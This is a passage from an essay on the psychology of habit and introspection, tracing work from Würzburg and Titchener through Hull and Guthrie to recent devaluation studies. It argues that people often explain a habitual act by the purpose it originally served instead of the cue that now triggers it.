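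Watt's and Ach's results can't show whether an unconscious purpose or a brain set guided their subjects, because both would produce the same replies and the same gaps in the reports. The driver's report of where she is going can be accurate on either view.

### Whether a set has a feel of its own

Messer thought people could feel their own sets, which would give them some way of introspecting a purpose even after the words for it had gone. His observers described their readiness for a task as an expectation with a definite direction, or as a feeling of clearing obstructions out of the way. When the task was to make a judgement, he believed people also had a distinctive experience of intending to relate two ideas, which is missing when one word merely follows another.

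Titchener accepted the sets but denied that any specific experience represents them. He could see how giving someone a problem might lead to new connections between their ideas, but not how it could create a new quality of consciousness. He also pointed out that Messer had defined judgement for his observers in advance, so they may partly have been restating their instructions. In Titchener's laboratory, W. H. Pyle had people wait for a second stimulus after a first and describe the wait. Pyle concluded that expectation consists of a bodily attitude, strained muscles and held breath, and does not require an image of what is coming.

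Pyle's account would explain why being ready feels like something, but not why being ready to add should feel different from being ready to subtract. Messer needs that difference if people are to tell from the feeling which task they are set for. Ach's results are also a problem for Messer. Ach thought that some awareness of determination accompanies nearly every directed response, but he found that this awareness faded with practice while the determining tendencies kept working. So even if a set has a feel of its own, people can apparently act on the set without that feeling.

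### Thoughts without images

The Würzburg observers also reported thoughts that contained no pictures, words or bodily sensations, which became known as imageless thoughts. Karl Bühler collected many such reports by asking people difficult questions. In one trial he asked whether it was true that to give every man his own would be to will justice and achieve chaos. The observer said yes, and explained that he suddenly thought of Herbert Spencer's objection that altruism fails to achieve its end. He had no images, and the only word was the name "Spencer", which he said to himself. Bühler concluded that thoughts are basic elements of experience, as different from images as images are from feelings.

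Titchener considered this related to the stimulus error, since the observer had said only what his thought was *about*. Ernst Dürr, one of the two observers Bühler relied on most, came to the same view. He repeatedly had the impression that he was just putting his thoughts into slightly different words.

Titchener's students at Cornell then tried to describe such experiences properly, and found images and muscular sensations. In Helen Clarke's study, one observer described pride as a slight tendency to straighten the neck and smile, together with a pleasant feeling. Humphrey objects that nobody who read these descriptions without their labels could tell which experiences they described. When a Cornell report is recognisable, it is usually because the observer has mentioned an object, as in "visual image of adult", which is what Titchener accused Bühler's observers of doing. Humphrey adds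 that if experience consisted only of sensations and images, the stimulus error would be impossible, because observers could not tell from the experience which object it referred to. Titchener's answer was that an idea gets its meaning from the other sensations and images around it, and he also claimed that the meaning can drop out of consciousness with practice.

Humphrey thinks the Würzburg side had the stronger case, and he notes that Alfred Binet in Paris and Robert Woodworth in the United States independently reported imageless thought. He also says that a majority vote can't settle the question, and that repeating the experiments would only add to the count on one side. The observers were experienced and apparently sincere, and they tended to find what their own laboratory's theory led them to expect.

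Titchener asked whether the observers in an earlier Cornell study, who had reported nothing but sensations and feelings, had been "unconsciously set, disposed, prejudiced towards sensationalism", and whether they would have found imageless thoughts if they had trained elsewhere. He was applying the Würzburg discovery to introspection itself. Describing one's experience is also a task, and an observer who has done it thousands of times may no longer notice how it directs what he finds. He can't correct for this by introspecting more carefully, since he would still be carrying out the same task. Changing the instructions wouldn't show whether the task had shaped his earlier reports either because, as with the rods, a different answer could mean that the experience itself had changed.

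## How a cue takes over from the situation in which it was learned

When the driver was learning her route to work, she probably thought about the office, read the signs and told herself "left here". Now she can make the turn without doing any of that, much as Watt's observers could follow a task they had stopped repeating to themselves. The sight of the junction, originally one part of the situation that led her to turn, is now enough to prompt the turn by itself.

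Titchener had a theory of how the other parts fall away, although he was trying to explain meaning rather than action. According to his context theory, a mental process gets its meaning from the other processes that gather round it. The printed word "dog" might bring up a picture of a dog, the sound of the word, or a slight shrinking back, and these would be its meaning. His "context" is in the person's mind, not in her surroundings. Titchener thought that the earliest context was bodily sensation, and that words and images came later. In his view, an animal took up a posture towards whatever was in front of it, and the sensations of that posture were what the thing meant.

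A context can come from almost anywhere. Titchener once sat on a platform behind an emphatic lecturer who was fond of the word "but". Ever since, his own sense of "but" had included a flash of a bald crown with a fringe of hair below it and a massive black shoulder, moving down and to the right. He remembered where the picture came from, but it now meant only "but" and had nothing to do with the lecture.

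A context can also fade. Titchener doubted that meaning has to be conscious, and suggested that the brain might carry it "in purely physiological terms". His best evidence came from watching himself recognise shades of grey. Sometimes the recognition consisted of a quiver in the stomach. At other times he found nothing except the grey, with no words, mood or bodily feeling. The greys he failed to recognise, however, produced plenty of experience. He offered this tentatively and said that other people would have to confirm it. He also said that it astonished him, which makes the report somewhat more credible, but the result was convenient for him because if recognition can occur with nothing conscious in it, there is less need for the imageless thoughts that the Würzburg psychologists believed in.

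### Weld's unfamiliar words

This theory is hard to test because the evidence for it tends to disappear. In 1917 Weld, a colleague of Titchener's at Cornell, tried to observe this disappearance as it happened. His *Meaning and Process as Distinguished by the Reaction Method* describes the theory's prediction that the images and feelings that give a word its meaning are vivid and complete at first. With practice they become dim and patchy, and they may eventually drop out, leaving only a "brain-habit".

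T. V. Moore had recently attacked the theory using familiar words such as "tree" and "fork". He asked people to react as soon as they understood a word or, on other trials, as soon as they had an image of the object. Understanding almost always came first. Weld objected that testing the theory requires unfamiliar words, because someone who has known the word "fork" since infancy may have lost whatever first gave it meaning.

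Weld chose 29 words that his observers did not know, such as *burin* (an engraver's tool) and *argali* (a wild sheep), and taught them with pen-and-ink drawings. He began timing once an observer could get through the list without looking at a drawing. Before each word, he told the observer to react either to the meaning or to a visual image.

The two main observers were graduate students, whom Weld calls D and R. D took 1,481.5 milliseconds on average to react to a meaning and 1,381.4 to react to an image. R took 582.9 for a meaning and 669.6 for an image. Weld asked them what they were doing and found that they had understood the instruction differently. D thought of a word's meaning as the connection between the word and a picture of the object, so he waited until he had both. R reacted to the first scrap of knowledge that came, but he had to wait for an image when the instruction called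 for one. Their times therefore can't settle whether meanings generally come before images.

The change in R's accompaniments is more informative. In the second series, 11 of his 14 meanings came with a visual image and one with a bodily feeling or an image of movement. In the eleventh, 4 of 15 were visual and 7 were bodily. Verbal meanings had also become more common since the early series. *Burin* came with the image of a hand making a cutting motion, and *hippogriff* with the word "animal". Weld had asked his observers to avoid words and movements as far as possible while they were learning, so most of these accompaniments probably appeared later.

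A pavon is a small flag on the shaft of a lance, but R came to think *pavon* meant "spear," which nobody had taught him. The lance had caught his eye in the drawing, and he began to picture it without the flag. Then the word "spear" replaced the picture.

R also took a three-week break before the ninth series. His average time for meanings rose from 391 to 641 milliseconds, and more of them came with visual images again. The slower times suggest that he was going back through the pictures, and had not just become more talkative after a rest.

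R gave no report for 55 of his 157 meanings, but this doesn't prove that brain habit was working alone. In the regular series, Weld did not ask for reports and wrote down only what the observers volunteered, so R may have left something out. In the last three series, R was sometimes unable to say how a meaning had come. This is better evidence for brain habit working alone, though he could still have missed something faint. Weld's results are good evidence that the accompaniments of a word change and get thinner with practice, but weak evidence that they vanish.

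Accompaniments don't always change as R's did. D kept his pictures to the end, though a single feature, such as the feet of the hippogriff, increasingly stood for the whole animal. A third observer, F, may show why accompaniments get replaced. At first he often reacted to an image of the object, which took about 1,400 milliseconds on average. With practice he reacted more and more to a feeling that he was "all right" to get the meaning, which took around 600. Once the feeling was enough to set off his reaction, he no longer had to wait for the image.

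### A part that brings back the whole

Weld's observers only had to understand a word, whereas the driver turned a steering wheel. Psychologists who studied action called the junction's effect on her redintegration. The philosopher William Hamilton had used the term for the way one part of a complex idea tends to bring back the rest. Hollingworth (1920), in *The Psychology of Functional Neuroses*, accepted that people might doubt whether part of an idea can occur, but thought nobody would doubt that part of a stimulus can. He redefined redintegration as a process in which part of a complex stimulus provokes the complete reaction a person once made to the whole, and he wanted to use it to explain neuroses. By his definition, it would be redintegration if a man who was once trapped in a burning theatre panicked years later at the smell of a struck match.

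The driver's weekday turn was originally a response to a whole situation, which included the time of day, the junction, and her wish to get to work. On Saturday the junction brought back the turn even though she had no wish to get to work. Redintegration explains how an act can return without the purpose it once served, but it also seems to predict far too many slips, since the driver must have passed the same junction on plenty of other Saturdays and turned right.

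Edwin Guthrie, an American learning theorist of the 1930s and 1940s, had a similar principle and a partial answer to this problem. *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement* (Lewis, 2021) sets out and tests his theory. According to Guthrie, the stimuli present when an animal starts a movement tend to bring the movement back when they recur, even if they occurred together only once. Rewards such as food or escape play no direct part in this learning. They only change the situation before the animal can attach a different movement to the same stimuli.

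Part of the answer is that no single stimulus produces the response by itself. Guthrie, in *Tolman on Associative Learning*, discusses rats that learned to pull in a pan of food by a string. A rat would already pull if somebody jiggled the string, smeared food on it, or drew the pan away while the rat's foot was on the edge. After the experimenter has used these inducements a few times, the rat pulls when it merely sees the string. But it must also be hungry, active, upright and not fighting. The stimulus that the experimenter controls is only a "convenient final touch", and we take most of the others for granted. Similarly, the driver turns left only when enough of the weekday situation is present. She may have been alone with her thoughts and driving at her usual speed on the Saturday when she slipped, and chatting on the Saturdays when she didn't.

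This answer is reasonable, but it can explain either outcome. If the turn occurs, we can say that enough of the old situation was present, and if it doesn't, that something was missing. Guthrie himself says that nobody can list all the stimuli that contribute to a response.

Guthrie's experiments with George Horton provide firmer support. They filmed cats escaping from a box by working a trigger. Lewis reports that each cat tended to take much the same pose at the trigger each time it escaped, although different cats took quite different poses. On Guthrie's theory, a cat that first got out by backing into the trigger would tend to back into it again because that is what it did last time, even though it had no need to.

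Lewis built a computer model to see whether repetition alone could produce learning. His model cat moves around a grid of 400 squares, and whenever it returns to a square, it repeats the last move it made there. It nearly always gets stuck in a loop and never escapes. When Lewis had it make a random move 5% of the time instead, the typical cat took about 19,000 moves to escape on the first trial and about 250 on the twentieth, even though the model included no reward. It still didn't find the shortest way out, which takes 34 moves. So an animal can improve a great deal by repeating its past moves, as long as something occasionally makes it try a different one.

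Tolman's more basic objection, in *A Reply to Professor Guthrie*, was that he couldn't see how a theory of repeated responses would ever explain latent learning, in which animals learn their way around a maze before they show it in what they do. Guthrie objected that Tolman's list of kinds of learning had no place for inappropriate reactions to signals, which Guthrie had often noticed in himself. He thought the list applied only to "very nice and very wise people". Both men have a point, since an animal that knows the layout of a maze may still take a wrong turn out of habit, as the driver did despite knowing where the shops were.

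### Hull's chain

So far the cue has been something outside the person. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), Hull used redintegration to work out how sensations from a person's own movements could take over from outside cues.

His version is abstract, but a dancing lesson illustrates it. A teacher calls out five steps, a few seconds apart, and a pupil makes each step as she hears it. At first, her second step follows her first only because the teacher's second call follows his first, so she would stop dancing if he stopped calling.

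Each step also produces sensations in her muscles and joints. The feel of the first step is present when the second call arrives, so she makes the second step in response to a combination of the two. By redintegration, either part of the combination gradually becomes able to bring on the second step alone. The feel of the second step likewise becomes a cue for the third, and so on. After enough practice, the teacher can make the first call and then keep quiet, and the sequence will run like this:

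first call → first step → feel of first step → second step → feel of second step → third step, and so on to the end.

Hull says the pupil now carries a kind of replica of the outside sequence. She can run through it faster than the teacher called it, and Hull uses this to explain foresight. If a sequence ends in an injury and the last response is to run away, an animal whose responses run ahead of events will leave before it gets hurt.

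In that case, each response before the final one only provides the cue for the next, so Hull calls these responses *pure stimulus acts*. As a test, Hull suggests asking someone how he buttons his coat with one hand, and which finger, if any, goes through the buttonhole. Most people can say very little. If you forbid the person to touch his coat, his hand will usually creep up to where the button would be and go through the motions, and then he can tell you. He finds out what he does by starting the sequence and observing it, which suggests that the feel of each movement brings on the next. But he might also be picturing the coat, and the test can't rule that out.

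The movements in such a performance are usually smaller than in real buttoning. Hull noticed the same thing in Thorndike's cats, some of which could get out of their box only by licking or scratching themselves. After long training, a vigorous scratch became a brief wave of the paw, because that was enough to make Thorndike open the door.

Acts that serve only as cues can also drop out altogether. Hull explains this using his definition of purpose as a stimulus that persists through a whole sequence, typically the cramps of hunger. Because this stimulus is present at every act, it becomes a cue for all of them. Suppose only the last of five acts achieves anything. After the first act, its feel prompts the second with a strength of 2. Hunger also prompts the second act with a strength of 2, the third with 3, the fourth with 4 and the fifth with 5. The total strength is 4 for the second act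 and 5 for the fifth, so the animal jumps straight from the first act to the last. The three acts in between no longer occur because nothing sets them off.

Hull compares this with a man who works out 49 × 67 on paper and, when asked again soon afterwards, says "3,283" at once. Titchener had described something similar in his own experience. A full image seemed to him to become a vague attitude through substitutions and short cuts rather than by gradual fading.

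Hull made up the numbers, and his jump depends on the assumption that hunger becomes a stronger cue for acts near the goal, or at least that its strength as a cue varies a good deal from act to act. He says that this would have to be settled by experiment. His definition of purpose is also strange, because a man can have hunger cramps all the way to the dentist without going there to eat. Many errands also have no obvious persisting stimulus. Titchener believed that his posture at the typewriter differed depending on whether he was preparing a lecture, answering the daily post or writing to a close friend. Hull would need something like that for every purpose, and it seems unlikely that driving to buy bread has its own posture.

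Each act in the chain supplies the cue for the next, so the sequence should sometimes continue after the hunger has gone. Experimenters could still test this prediction.

### Spoiling the outcome

*The Pull of the Past* (Neal, Wood and colleagues, 2011) summarises a test for habit in rats called the outcome-devaluation test. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food worthless by feeding the rat until it is full or by pairing the food with a toxin. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should now stop. After long training, rats keep pressing, which psychologists take as a sign of habit.

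Wood and Neal (2007) propose in *A New Look at Habits and the Interface Between Habits and Goals* that the cue for a person's habit could be a place, someone who is usually there, or, as in Hull's chain, the response that usually comes just before. Neal and colleagues then ran a devaluation test with popcorn at a campus cinema.

Researchers told 98 cinema-goers that they were studying personality and taste in films. Each person received a bottle of water and a box of popcorn, watched 15 minutes of trailers and handed back the box to be weighed. The popcorn was either an hour old or a week old. Another 60 people did the same in a meeting room, with music videos instead of trailers. Everyone rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, which was the measure of habit. People disliked the stale popcorn whether or not they had the habit.

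In the cinema, people with weak habits ate less stale popcorn than fresh, a difference of about 30% of a box. People with strong habits ate about 63% of the box either way, according to Neal and colleagues. In the meeting room, people with equally strong habits ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. People with strong habits could evidently tell the difference and act on it, but in the cinema they mostly didn't.

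"Either way" is slightly too strong. In the cinema, people with strong habits ate an estimated 10% or so of a box more when the popcorn was fresh. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .162), but in a fairly small group that doesn't prove there was none. The case depends on the overall pattern, in which the effect of freshness varied with both habit and place, and that pattern only just reached significance (*p* = .043). Another result fits the case a little less well. People who liked their popcorn more ate more of it, and this relationship was not reliably weaker in people with strong habits.

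In a second experiment, all 89 participants ate in the cinema, holding the box by a handle that left only one hand free. Among people with strong habits, those who used their usual hand ate, if anything, slightly more stale popcorn than fresh. Those who had to use the other hand ate less stale popcorn than fresh, by about 13% of a box, a marginal result (*p* = .063). The combined effect of habit, hand and freshness was significant (*p* = .029). Neal and colleagues think that using the unfamiliar hand interrupted the automatic response and let people's preferences guide them. Scores on a quiz about the trailers gave no evidence that switching hands worked by drawing people's attention to the popcorn.

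Nobody knows what the cue was. It might have been the auditorium, the time of the evening, or something else about going to the cinema. It can't have been the popcorn or its container, because both were the same in the meeting room. Neal and colleagues doubt that it was other people, because they seated everyone far apart.

In a study of habitual runners, experimenters flashed words too briefly for the runners to notice. Words for the places where they ran, such as "forest", brought running to mind, but words for their reasons for running did not. Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) add that a person may mistake a response that a cue has brought to mind for her own choice.

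### What else the popcorn could have been for

Critics have objected that people who keep eating stale popcorn may still have a purpose in doing so. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that regular popcorn eaters may feel a visit to the cinema isn't complete without popcorn, and may put up with the taste for the sake of the evening. This would also explain why they left the stale popcorn uneaten in the meeting room, where it wasn't part of a cinema visit.

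*Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* makes the objection more general. People may eat popcorn for its smell, for the sound of chewing it, or just to have something to do, and an experimenter who spoils one of these leaves the others intact. A devaluation test assumes that the act has a single goal and that the experimenter has identified it.

The result with the other hand counts somewhat against the first of these explanations. Someone who wants popcorn to complete her evening can satisfy that wish by eating with her left hand, yet people with strong habits seemed to become choosier when they had to switch hands. But eating with the other hand may also spoil the evening a bit, and the result was marginal.

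The outcome may also have kept some of its value. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* argues that most studies in which people or animals kept responding had used weak or incomplete devaluation. In one, smokers had a cigarette before the test, which reduced their craving. They still spent more than 40% of their effort working for tobacco, perhaps because a smoker knows that she will want another cigarette soon. A rat that has learned that the food makes it ill can still go to the food tray and refuse to eat. The same doubt applies to the stale popcorn. People rated it 2.7 out of 7 on average and the fresh popcorn only 3.6, so staleness made mediocre popcorn rather bad. A stronger test would use popcorn that nobody could want, but hardly anyone would eat it, and Neal and colleagues had to exclude people who ate none.

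These objections don't change the finding that the cinema mattered, since people with the same habit responded differently to the same stale popcorn there than in another room. Either a cue in the cinema or a purpose that only the cinema could serve would explain the difference. To tell which, an experimenter would have to know everything regular popcorn eaters want from eating it and remove all of it. Neal and colleagues chose to spoil the taste partly because most people in a pilot study gave taste as their reason for eating popcorn. If the regular eaters were really eating to complete their evening, taking people's word for their purpose led the researchers to spoil the wrong thing.

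## Reporting the original purpose in place of the present cue

The popcorn eaters who gave taste as their reason may have been describing how their habit began. Perhaps they first bought popcorn at the cinema because they liked it, and now eat it there whether they like it or not. The driver would make a similar mistake if she explained Saturday's left turn by saying "I was going to the office", which was true on the mornings when she learned to turn there.

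The argument that people tend to make this mistake has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A cue in the present situation sets off the act, and would do so even if the agent no longer had the purpose that the act once served.
2. The cue gained this power in an original context, in which the act did serve that purpose.
3. The original purpose is easier to name than the cue.
4. When someone asks the agent why she acted, she gives the explanation that is easiest to name.
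5. Therefore, she names the original purpose.

Her answer may be true as history and still false about what is making her act now.

Redintegration would explain how a cue comes to trigger an action, and the devaluation tests are some evidence that the cue can still trigger it after the purpose is gone. Wood and Neal add that habits form slowly and change little when a person's goals change. *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change* draws the practical conclusion that changing someone's intentions does little to change their habits.

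The claim that purposes are easier to name than cues also has some support. *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) describes two diary studies in which people reported every hour on what they were doing, thinking and feeling. When they were doing something they did almost daily in the same setting, they were likely to be thinking about something else, so they would have had little chance to notice a cue. But presumably they weren't thinking about their purpose either, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Another reason may be that people can name a purpose they didn't have in mind, as the driver can when her passenger asks where she is going. To name the cue, she would have to know what she would have done without it, which she can't observe on a single trip.

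The weakest premise, that people give whichever explanation is easiest to name, describes a tendency at most. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests that people may credit habit less often than they should, perhaps because planning takes conscious attention and habit often doesn't, but leaves this to future research. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* opens by remarking that ordinary people often mention habits when explaining what they do. The driver might well say "Sorry, habit", which would be right but wouldn't name the cue. The man Ach hypnotised offered no purpose and said only that he had the need to say eight.

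### From sensations to purposes

The argument uses two of Titchener's ideas, the stimulus error and the fading of a meaning with practice, but he applied both to descriptions of experience. Using them to explain mistakes about purpose extends the stimulus error well beyond his use, because here the agent leaves out a cause and replaces it with something from the past. Feest thinks the stimulus error matters in areas of psychology other than perception and consciousness, but she is concerned with researchers who draw conclusions about the mind from the tasks they set their subjects. She does not discuss reports of purpose.

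Titchener came a little closer to extending the stimulus error to reports of purposes when he called it one aspect of a more general error, *Kundgabe* (German for, roughly, "making known"). An observer makes this error when he states what he knows or means instead of describing what he experiences. A man who says "I was trying to find a rhyme" makes his aim known without describing his experience.

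Still, Titchener would probably have rejected the extension. He wrote that the data of introspection "tell us nothing of mental causation". For him, an ideal report accurately describes a conscious process, and the cause of that process has to be inferred. On this view, someone who names the wrong cause has not introspected badly, because introspection could never have given her the right one. Even the right answer might look like a stimulus error. If an observer at Cornell had explained a movement by saying "I saw the kitchen", he would have named an object, whereas Titchener would have wanted a description of what the seeing was like.

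This objection is a good reason not to call the mistake a stimulus error without qualification. It does not weaken the argument, which concludes only that the agent is wrong about a cause. If anything, Titchener's view makes that conclusion more likely, because an agent who cannot introspect the cause of her act has to infer it from what she knows, including her original purpose.

### An afternoon coffee

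A woman gets a coffee from the office kitchen at about three every afternoon. She started four years ago, when her baby kept her up at night and she could hardly stay awake at her desk. Both she and the child now sleep well. When a colleague asks why she is getting coffee, she says, "I'm tired."

She may well feel a bit tired, in which case she has described her feeling accurately. But her colleague will also take her to mean that she is getting coffee *because* she is tired, and she has to infer that connection.

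The cue could be her tiredness, the hour on her computer screen, or the sight of the kitchen, which she passes on her way back from a daily meeting. On an ordinary afternoon all three are present, so her behaviour can show which one matters only on unusual days. If tiredness is the cue, she should want coffee at eleven in the morning after a bad night, even at a desk far from the kitchen, and not want it on afternoons when she is wide awake. If it is the hour, she should look for coffee at three even when she is well rested and working in another building. If it is the kitchen, she should pour herself a cup when she passes it at eleven, even if she isn't tired, and not think of coffee on days when the meeting is on another floor.

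She might do none of these things. As Guthrie pointed out, a stimulus usually works only in combination with others, so it may take both the hour and the kitchen to prompt her. It would then be better to start with an ordinary afternoon and remove one feature at a time. Either way, she would have to keep records for weeks, since she might skip coffee on any given day because of a headache.

Watching for the cue tomorrow would be quicker, but less reliable. Titchener adopted the German psychologist Müller's distinction between *free* mental states, which the intention to observe has not influenced, and *controlled* ones, which arise under that intention. He thought nobody was entitled to assume that what is true of controlled states is also true of free ones. Habits present a further difficulty, because watching oneself closely is a recognised way of breaking them. The woman might stand at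 the kitchen door wondering why she had come and then go back to her desk.

Suppose the records show that tiredness is the cue after all. She names the right cue when she says "I'm tired", but she can still be wrong about her purpose. After many exhausted afternoons, a heavy feeling behind the eyes may be enough to send her to the kitchen whether or not she wants to wake up. To test this, her colleague could tell her that the machine has only decaffeinated coffee today. If she wants to wake up, she should leave it or look for tea. If the feeling sets off the routine, she will probably fill her cup. As with the popcorn, though, she might have another purpose, such as stretching her legs, that the decaffeinated coffee serves just as well.

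Tiredness could also make her drink coffee more often without being the cue or part of her purpose. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* starts from earlier findings that people act more from habit when their self-control is depleted, and that sleepiness weakens self-control. If sleepiness does make people more habitual, the sight of the kitchen would lead to coffee more often on days when the woman is tired. Her records would then show a link between tiredness and coffee, which she would take as proof that she drinks coffee to wake up. To check whether tiredness is only strengthening her habits, she could see whether she also does other habitual things more often on those days, such as taking her usual biscuit. If she does, that would suggest that tiredness weakens her self-control in general.

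### Whether the purpose is part of what the cue means

The woman could defend her answer by saying that waking up is part of what the kitchen means to her. On Titchener's context theory, the thought of feeling more awake might be one of the mental processes that give the sight of the kitchen its meaning. She would then be correctly telling her colleague what the kitchen means to her.

That may be true on some afternoons. But what something means now can differ from what it meant in its original context. Titchener's picture of the lecturer's shoulder came to mean only "but", and Weld's observer R came to think that a pavon was a spear. The kitchen's present meaning is therefore a poor guide to why the woman first went there. The thought of waking up could also cross her mind every afternoon without influencing her, while the sight of the kitchen alone prompted her to go in. The decaffeinated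 coffee is a better test than her description of the thought, because if the thought guides her, she should behave differently when coffee can't wake her up.

If the thought does guide her, she has made no mistake, and the argument's first premise is false in her case. Psychologists disagree about how often this happens. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, hold that people automatically repeat actions that were often rewarded in a given setting, and that habits and goals are separate systems that interact. De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied that Wood and her colleagues dismiss goal-based explanations too easily. They think the issue is how far habitual behaviour depends on direct links between stimulus and response, and how far on representations of goals. The argument from original context requires the behaviour to depend on direct links.

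### Lying, forgetting and rationalising

The coffee drinker isn't lying, since she believes what she tells her colleague. A liar might know that she wanted to escape a dull conversation, and could say so if someone gave her an incentive.

She hasn't forgotten the cue either, because she never noticed that the kitchen had any effect on her. If she had seen the kitchen, thought "coffee", and lost the thought by the time she sat down, her colleague could have got a better answer by asking sooner. Her mistake requires a fairly good memory, because she has to remember what coffee used to do for her.

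Rationalising is harder to rule out. It usually means finding a reason that makes an act look sensible or respectable, whether or not the person ever acted on it. The coffee drinker did once act on the reason she gives, and it need not flatter her. A driver who says on a Saturday that she was going to the office doesn't make herself look any more sensible. But someone can also pick out an old purpose because it sounds respectable, and then the answer is both a rationalisation and a report of the original purpose. One could test for rationalising with people whose original purpose is a little embarrassing, such as smokers who started in order to impress somebody. If they name a more dignified purpose, they are probably rationalising.

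### Restating the instruction

Weld came across something like this mistake in his experiment with unfamiliar words. In some series he asked his observers to say, after they had reacted, what they were doing while they waited for a meaning or an image, and told them not to describe their mental processes. They found this hard. Weld explains that accepting the instruction was enough to put them in the right attitude, and that the obvious answer to his question was to repeat the instruction. Here he cites Titchener's 1912 paper on the difference between describing an experience and stating a meaning.

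An instruction is the original context of whatever an observer does in an experiment, so Weld's remark supports the premise that original contexts are easy to name. It also shows that restating an instruction can hide differences between observers. If D and R had each said "I react when I grasp the meaning", Weld would not have known that D was waiting for a picture and R was not.

But Weld makes this remark in passing and doesn't count how often it happened. His observers also improved. After repeated trials, R could say that when he was waiting for a meaning he was "set to react as soon as it means at all". More importantly, restating the instruction was not false. It left out how the two men were carrying out the instruction, but both were still following it, whereas the coffee drinker is no longer trying to get through the day on three hours' sleep.

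### Loud voices and keen runners

An experiment with students who often went to sports stadiums comes closer to the case in which the purpose is gone. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *How do habits guide behavior?*, reasoned that regular visitors get used to speaking loudly there. Each of 102 students searched photographs of either stadiums or kitchens for a hidden boot and said "boot" into a microphone when they found it. Half of the students expected to visit a stadium afterwards, which was meant to give them the goal of being loud.

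When shown pictures of stadiums, students spoke about one decibel louder for each extra point on a 16-point scale of how habitually they went to stadiums. When they were shown pictures of kitchens, the habit made practically no difference. Expecting a visit made students keener to come across as loud, but it didn't reliably change the effect of the pictures on habitual visitors. People raise their voices in a stadium to make themselves heard, but these students were sitting alone in a small room, so the pictures seem to have prompted louder speech even though its original purpose was absent. Neal and colleagues don't report asking the students why they had spoken so loudly, so nobody knows whether they would have said "so that you could hear me".

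The same researchers did collect explanations from their runners. For these runners, words such as "forest" brought running to mind, but words for their goals did not. Before the experiment, each runner named two personal goals, such as losing weight or relaxing, and rated how important each was in motivating them to run. Runners with stronger habits rated their goals as more important (a correlation of .54), but these ratings were almost unrelated to how strongly the goals were linked with running in the word test (.07).

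This would be expected if habitual runners were reporting why they took up running. People who cared a lot about their weight would have run more often, formed stronger habits, and kept naming weight as their reason after a place had become enough to bring running to mind. But they may also still care about their weight, and would give up running if it made them fatter. The word test measured how quickly 53 students recognised "running" and "jogging", which is very different from what makes someone go for a run, and the advantage for places in strong habits was only just significant (*p* = .048). Runners with moderate habits did show links to their goals, so they may have been right to mention those goals.

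People also recognized the influence of their surroundings. In a pilot study, Neal and colleagues asked 105 other students how important their goals and the external context were in causing them to run. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average ratings were 4.97 for goals and 4.80 for context. Students with stronger habits rated both as more important. Since students rated context almost as highly as goals when a questionnaire mentioned it, people may leave it out of ordinary answers partly because "why?" sounds like a request for a purpose.

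### What coffee drinkers say

Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, compared people's explanations with what they did. One of their studies followed 112 American college students who drank coffee. Miller (2022), in *Wake up and smell the habit*, reports that the students considered tiredness about twice as important as habit in getting them to drink it. The researchers then recorded the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week. Habit influenced their coffee drinking as strongly as tiredness did.

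The students were therefore right that tiredness mattered but wrong about how much it mattered compared with habit. They also knew a good deal about their habits, which Mazar and Wood measured partly by asking how often they had drunk coffee in a given setting and how automatic it felt. So a student could report that she drank coffee automatically and still say that tiredness was the main reason. The comparison is a little unfair to anyone who is tired every afternoon, because tiredness that hardly varies can't predict on which afternoons she will have coffee, however much it matters to her.

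The other study was an experiment with 809 adults, which gives better evidence about causes because the researchers created the habit themselves. Participants recalled a happy, unhappy or neutral memory, then repeatedly pressed a left-hand or right-hand key. The researchers then asked them to help by doing extra trials, and they answered "yes" or "no" by pressing one of the two keys. People who had practised the "no" key more were more likely to refuse than people who had practised both keys equally. According to Miller, key practice had much more to do with participants' answers than mood did, but participants were more likely to explain their answers by their mood.

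People still made the mistake when offered money for accurate explanations, so they were probably not lying or being careless. But the experiment does not support the idea that they were naming an original purpose. Their key presses originated in an exercise they had just done, and they could easily have said, "I'd been pressing that key a lot." Instead, they mentioned a mood, which had nothing to do with how they had learned to press the key.

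Mazar and Wood explain the mistake differently. They think that people trust their own feelings too much and tend to see actions as directed at goals, and that these tendencies lead them to build shared theories of why anyone does anything. In an article for CNN (2022), they add that habit is an unsatisfying explanation, so people come up with more compelling ones. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had already proposed that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them. Mazar and Wood also found that people overlooked habit when explaining other people's behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson's proposal fits this finding better than the argument from original context does, because people could hardly have been remembering how a stranger came to drink coffee.

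In the coffee study, the two explanations are hard to separate, because wanting to stay awake is both a common reason for taking up coffee and what most people would guess. A researcher could separate them by finding people who took up coffee for different reasons, some to stay awake and others to chat with colleagues who have since left. If the second group now say they go to the kitchen for the company, they are probably reporting the original purpose. If they say they are tired, they must have got that answer from somewhere else.

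## Explaining one's behaviour from common beliefs about causes

A woman who started drinking coffee for the company, and now says she drinks it because she is tired, may have found her answer as a stranger would, from knowing that people usually drink coffee because they are tired. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people generally explain their judgements and choices this way. When asked how something affected them, they consider whether it is the sort of thing that would have that effect, rather than consulting a memory of the effect. If it is, they report it as a cause.

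Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. This sounds like introspection, but they suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, settled on the obvious answer, and checked only that his worst enemies weren't there. An outsider might not know who his enemies are, but the check doesn't tell the man what made him enjoy the party.

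These beliefs about causes have several sources. Some come from explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light was changing. Others are taken for granted by everyone in a culture, such as the belief that flowers please people. Still others come from experience, or what seems like experience, as when a golfer says he is always grouchy after a bad round. When no such belief comes to mind, people may pick a cause that resembles the effect.

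Nisbett and Wilson think people go wrong because they apply these beliefs to cases they don't fit, not because most of the beliefs are false. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger, because a blow is hard to overlook and is a well-known reason for disliking someone. People should therefore be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes.

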